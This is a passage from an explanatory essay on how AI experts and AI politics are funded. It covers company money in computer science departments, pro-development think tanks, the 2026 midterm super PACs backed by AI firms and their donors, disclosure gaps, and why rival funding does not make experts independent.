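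AI executives also pay for research on present harms. Sam Altman gave $14 million towards a $60 million study of unconditional cash, one possible response to job losses from AI. According to Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026), about a third of 3,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years and the others received $50. The larger payments gave people more freedom over work and housing but didn't solve problems such as chronic illness. Like some AI safety donors, Altman had helped pay for a study whose results were less encouraging than he had hoped. He has since become less enthusiastic about a universal basic income.

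### Technology money in computer science departments

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) has the most detailed count of company money among academics. Its title alludes to Project Whitecoat, in which the tobacco company Philip Morris looked for scientists who might testify against limits on second-hand smoke.

Abdalla and Abdalla listed 267 research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They searched the professors' websites and CVs for ties to 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and coded each tie as "yes", "no" or "unknown". They counted a professor as directly funded if the professor had ever won a grant or award from one of the companies. A broader measure also included graduate funding from the companies and any past job at one of them, even an internship. They counted a professor as working on AI ethics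 if the professor had published at least one paper on the subject between January 2015 and April 2020.

| Professors | Direct company funding, where known | Any financial tie, where known |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The percentages leave out everyone whose website gave too little information, 118 of the 267 in the case of direct funding. Direct funding was unknown for 16 of the 49 professors with an ethics paper, so the true share who had it could be from 39 to 71 percent. The four universities are also among the richest and best connected, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn against generalising to all academics.

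The 97 percent figure is easy to misuse because it counts even a summer internship 15 years ago as a tie. It would also count Gebru's job at Google, although she is one of the company's fiercest critics. The study also doesn't show that companies sought out ethicists in particular. Among professors working on any kind of AI whose funding was known, 48 of 83 (58 percent) had direct company funding, the same share as among the ethicists.

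Abdalla and Abdalla argue that people who depend on companies for grants gradually come to favour questions that companies like, such as how to make an algorithm fairer instead of whether anyone should use it. They say they can't prove any intent to influence academics, and they believe that most academics do honest work. They didn't compare what professors with and without ties wrote, and could hardly have done so for ethics, where only one of the 33 professors had no tie.

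The companies also have a presence at research conferences. At NeurIPS, all but one of the ethics workshops between 2015 and 2019 had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, at a big technology company. The exception was about finance, and its organisers included the heads of AI at four large banks. Google sponsored the first three meetings of FAccT, a conference on the fairness of computer systems.

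These figures are old, and newer research has measured industry authorship instead. In 2023 Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* that 38 percent of papers at leading AI conferences in 2020 had at least one author from industry, up from 22 percent in 2000. The increase shows closer collaboration but not how many professors take company money. Nobody seems to have repeated the Grey Hoodie count since ChatGPT made AI companies much richer.

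### Pro-development experts

In the pro-development camp, the expert and the donor are often the same person. Marc Andreessen, who wrote *Why AI Will Save the World* in 2023, co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the firm has billions of dollars in AI start-ups. No outside donor created his opinions, but he profits if people act on them. David Sacks and company scientists who play down the danger are in a similar position.

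Other pro-development experts work at think tanks. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University, whose scholars often argue against heavy regulation of AI, has received money from Charles Koch's foundations for decades. Meta helped start the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that opposes stricter rules for American technology companies. No reliable total exists for what such donors spend on AI experts, because a general grant to a think tank may also pay for work on taxes or housing.

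Some of the newest groups keep their donors secret, so someone who hears one of their experts can't find out who is paying. Build American AI campaigns for a light national framework and gets money from Leading the Future, the main pro-development super PAC. Innovation Council Action backs the Trump administration's approach to AI. Both are non-profits, which NOTUS explained can run advertisements about a candidate's record on AI without naming their donors, as long as they avoid phrases such as "vote for".

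### Money for elections

The largest recent sums went to elections. Two rival networks of super PACs, which can spend without limit but must disclose their donors, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light national rules that override state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and its parent, Public First Action, is a non-profit that doesn't have to disclose its donors. Published totals differ because they count different things.

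| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised, by its own account | More than $140 million with affiliates, by April 2026 | More than $80 million by June, before another $20 million from Anthropic |
| Visible in election filings | About $76 million received by the main super PAC, to mid-October | $24.3 million passed from the non-profit to its super PACs |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own account |
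| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The fundraising claims come from two Axios articles, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* gives the $76 million figure. It also notes that $47 million of the main super PAC's payments went to other committees, so adding the transfers to the advertisements would count the same money twice. The figures for spending and winners come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

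AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a stricter count from the writer Molly White's tracker (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The two networks' own totals come to $117 million. The difference may include overheads, state races and issue advertising, which a tracker of spending on federal candidates would miss.

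Hardly any of this money pays for expertise. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes two advertisements that Leading the Future paid for, one praising a Democrat for fighting Trump's movement and the other calling a Republican a "MAGA warrior". Neither mentioned AI. Public First's super PACs also praised or attacked Trump depending on the audience. Such advertisements can help candidates win, but they can't make anyone look like an authority on AI.

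The networks concentrated on one New York primary, where they spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI law, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, a prominent advocate of regulation, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The group's 41 winning candidates are also weak evidence of its influence, because many held safe seats.

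Election money can still raise someone's standing indirectly. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, the architects of two major state AI laws, and NDTV Profit wrote that they would bring "expertise to Congress". They had done that work before the super PAC helped them, but a seat in Congress will make journalists more likely to quote them, so the money amplifies the standing they already had.

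### Which side the AI companies take

Most of the visible political money from the AI industry goes to groups that oppose strict regulation. Leading the Future has reported raising about $76 million, mainly from Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, their firm, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Meta announced another $65 million for super PACs in state races, bringing the total to about $141 million. That is a little over three times the amount on the other side, where Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million and Dario Amodei gave that group's super PAC $1 million.

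The ratio could be smaller, because Public First's other donors are mostly unknown. Public First says it has raised more than $100 million, including Anthropic's gifts. If every dollar had come from AI companies and their staff, the ratio would fall to about 1.4 to one. The much larger sums that critics sometimes cite for the other side cover all of the donors' political giving, much of which may have had nothing to do with AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, puts those totals at $116 million for Andreessen and Horowitz and $50 million for the Brockmans in this election cycle.

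Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that Anthropic's staff had given candidates more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026, or about $12,500 per donor, which implies only about 70 donors. OpenAI's staff had given more than $300,000. Many of the biggest donors at OpenAI appeared to work on safety, while the company's president was financing the other side.

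This pattern counts against the claim that the AI industry invented talk of extinction for its own benefit. If the industry as a whole wanted the rules that worried experts propose, its richest political donors wouldn't be paying to stop them. But their spending doesn't rule out the narrower claim that strict rules would favour Anthropic over its competitors.

Anthropic has asked for some policies that could hurt its business and others that would help it. Anthropic (2026) called for governments to check companies' safety claims, fine those that break the rules and ultimately be able to block dangerous models. Those powers could cost Anthropic a great deal. It also asked for tighter limits on chip exports and on distillation (training a cheaper model on a better one's answers). Both limits would protect it from Chinese competitors.

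OpenAI is harder to classify because wealth from the company pays for both research on AI's dangers and a campaign against strict rules. Its foundation, which owns 26 percent of the company, planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, partly on making AI safer and preparing for biological threats, as Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reported. The company may want people to take the risks seriously but leave the solutions to it, or the people in charge of the two budgets may disagree.

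The OpenAI Foundation also funds community groups. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 non-profits, five times the size of Humanity AI's open call. The recipients include local news organisations and arts groups, which may later want to criticise OpenAI. Recipients can use any company's tools or none, but a small newspaper that takes the money might still hesitate to investigate OpenAI.

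### What Public First doesn't disclose

Anthropic bars Public First Action from using its gifts to influence elections, as Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* first reported. If the non-profit kept to those terms, the $24.3 million it passed to its super PACs came from other donors, whose names are secret. The restriction also has less effect than it seems to, because a group that can pay for staff and research with Anthropic's money can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

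Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised this arrangement in a movement that demands openness from AI companies. The few donors who gave directly to the super PACs are publicly known. They include Jan Leike, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, who gave $500,000. Coefficient funds Transformer, so the criticism is some evidence of the publication's independence.

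Leading the Future was more open about its donors, but not fully. Perplexity, a government contractor that can't legally give to super PACs, contributed $100,000 through a separate company. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, reports that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, but no ruling has settled the matter.

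### "Rivals are funded too"

Google once dismissed research by the Campaign for Accountability, a group critical of Google, because Oracle, a rival software company, helped pay for it. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that the same reasoning would cast doubt on everything Google pays academics to write. Defenders of AI safety make the same kind of reply to Sacks, and it is a fair answer to anyone who singles out one camp.

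But the reply doesn't make any of the experts independent. In the earlier example, an expert had a 30 percent chance of warning of catastrophe if the danger was real and a 20 percent chance if it wasn't, so each warning multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5. The chances of a reassurance were 70 and 80 percent, so each reassurance multiplies the odds by 0.875. Suppose a listener who starts at 5 percent hears ten warnings and ten reassurances. If all 20 experts are independent and nobody selected them for their views, the odds rise by a factor of 15 (1.5¹⁰ × 0.875¹⁰) and the chance of danger becomes 44 percent. If one donor picked the ten who warn and another picked the ten who reassure, the listener learns nothing and stays at 5 percent.

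Combining two biased panels doesn't produce a fair one. A reporter who quotes one expert from each may think the result is balanced, but would have got the same quotations whatever the truth was. In the simulations of drug research, a second funder helped because it chose scientists at random, which neither Ford nor Andreessen does.

Rival funding does help when people argue about evidence, because an expert with an opposing donor has a reason to look for mistakes that allies would overlook. Anyone can then check whether those mistakes are real.

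The size and source of the money also matter, and the camps differ a great deal.

| Camp | Size | Dependence on one donor | Donors' financial interest | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety non-profits | About $554 million in 2025 | High: about 70% from Coefficient | Small for its main donors, larger for Anthropic's founders and staff | Good for large grants, though some donors are anonymous |
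| AI ethics groups | $100 million a year promised by Humanity AI; other grants unknown | Low for Humanity AI, which has ten funders; unknown for most institutes | Mostly indirect; holdings of technology shares unknown | Fairly good for foundation grants |
| University computer scientists | Company funding unknown in dollars | Unknown | High where AI companies pay | Patchy: direct funding unknown for 44% of the professors studied |
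| Pro-development experts | Unknown | Unknown | High for AI investors and companies, unclear for the Koch foundations | Poor for several advocacy groups |
| Leading the Future (elections) | $76 million in filings, more than $140 million claimed | Shared by a few donors | High | Super PAC donors public, affiliated non-profit's donors secret |
| Public First (elections and advocacy) | More than $100 million claimed | Up to 40% from Anthropic | High for Anthropic, unknown for most others | Poor: most donors secret |

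AI safety has the most visible funding and depends most on one donor, so its critics are right that it has the greatest known risk of a single funder's convictions deciding who gets heard. But the donors who stand to gain most directly, as drug companies do from their own trials, are the pro-development donors and the companies that fund computer scientists.

Nobody can say whether pro-development experts have more or less money than AI ethics researchers, because so much of the funding passes through companies and secretive non-profits. AI safety may look unusually dependent on its donors partly because Coefficient publishes its grants, whereas outsiders can't see how much a camp depends on donors it hides.

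Competition between camps also does little for people who disagree with their own side. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that AI safety policy in Washington depends on a handful of groups that think alike about tactics. His example is a draft bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would have turned the most ambitious state AI laws into federal ones while overriding many others. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht, who liked the draft, fears that legislators who care about safety but disagree with these groups will learn to keep quiet. New money from AI company staff could fund a wider range of groups or make the existing ones harder to contradict.
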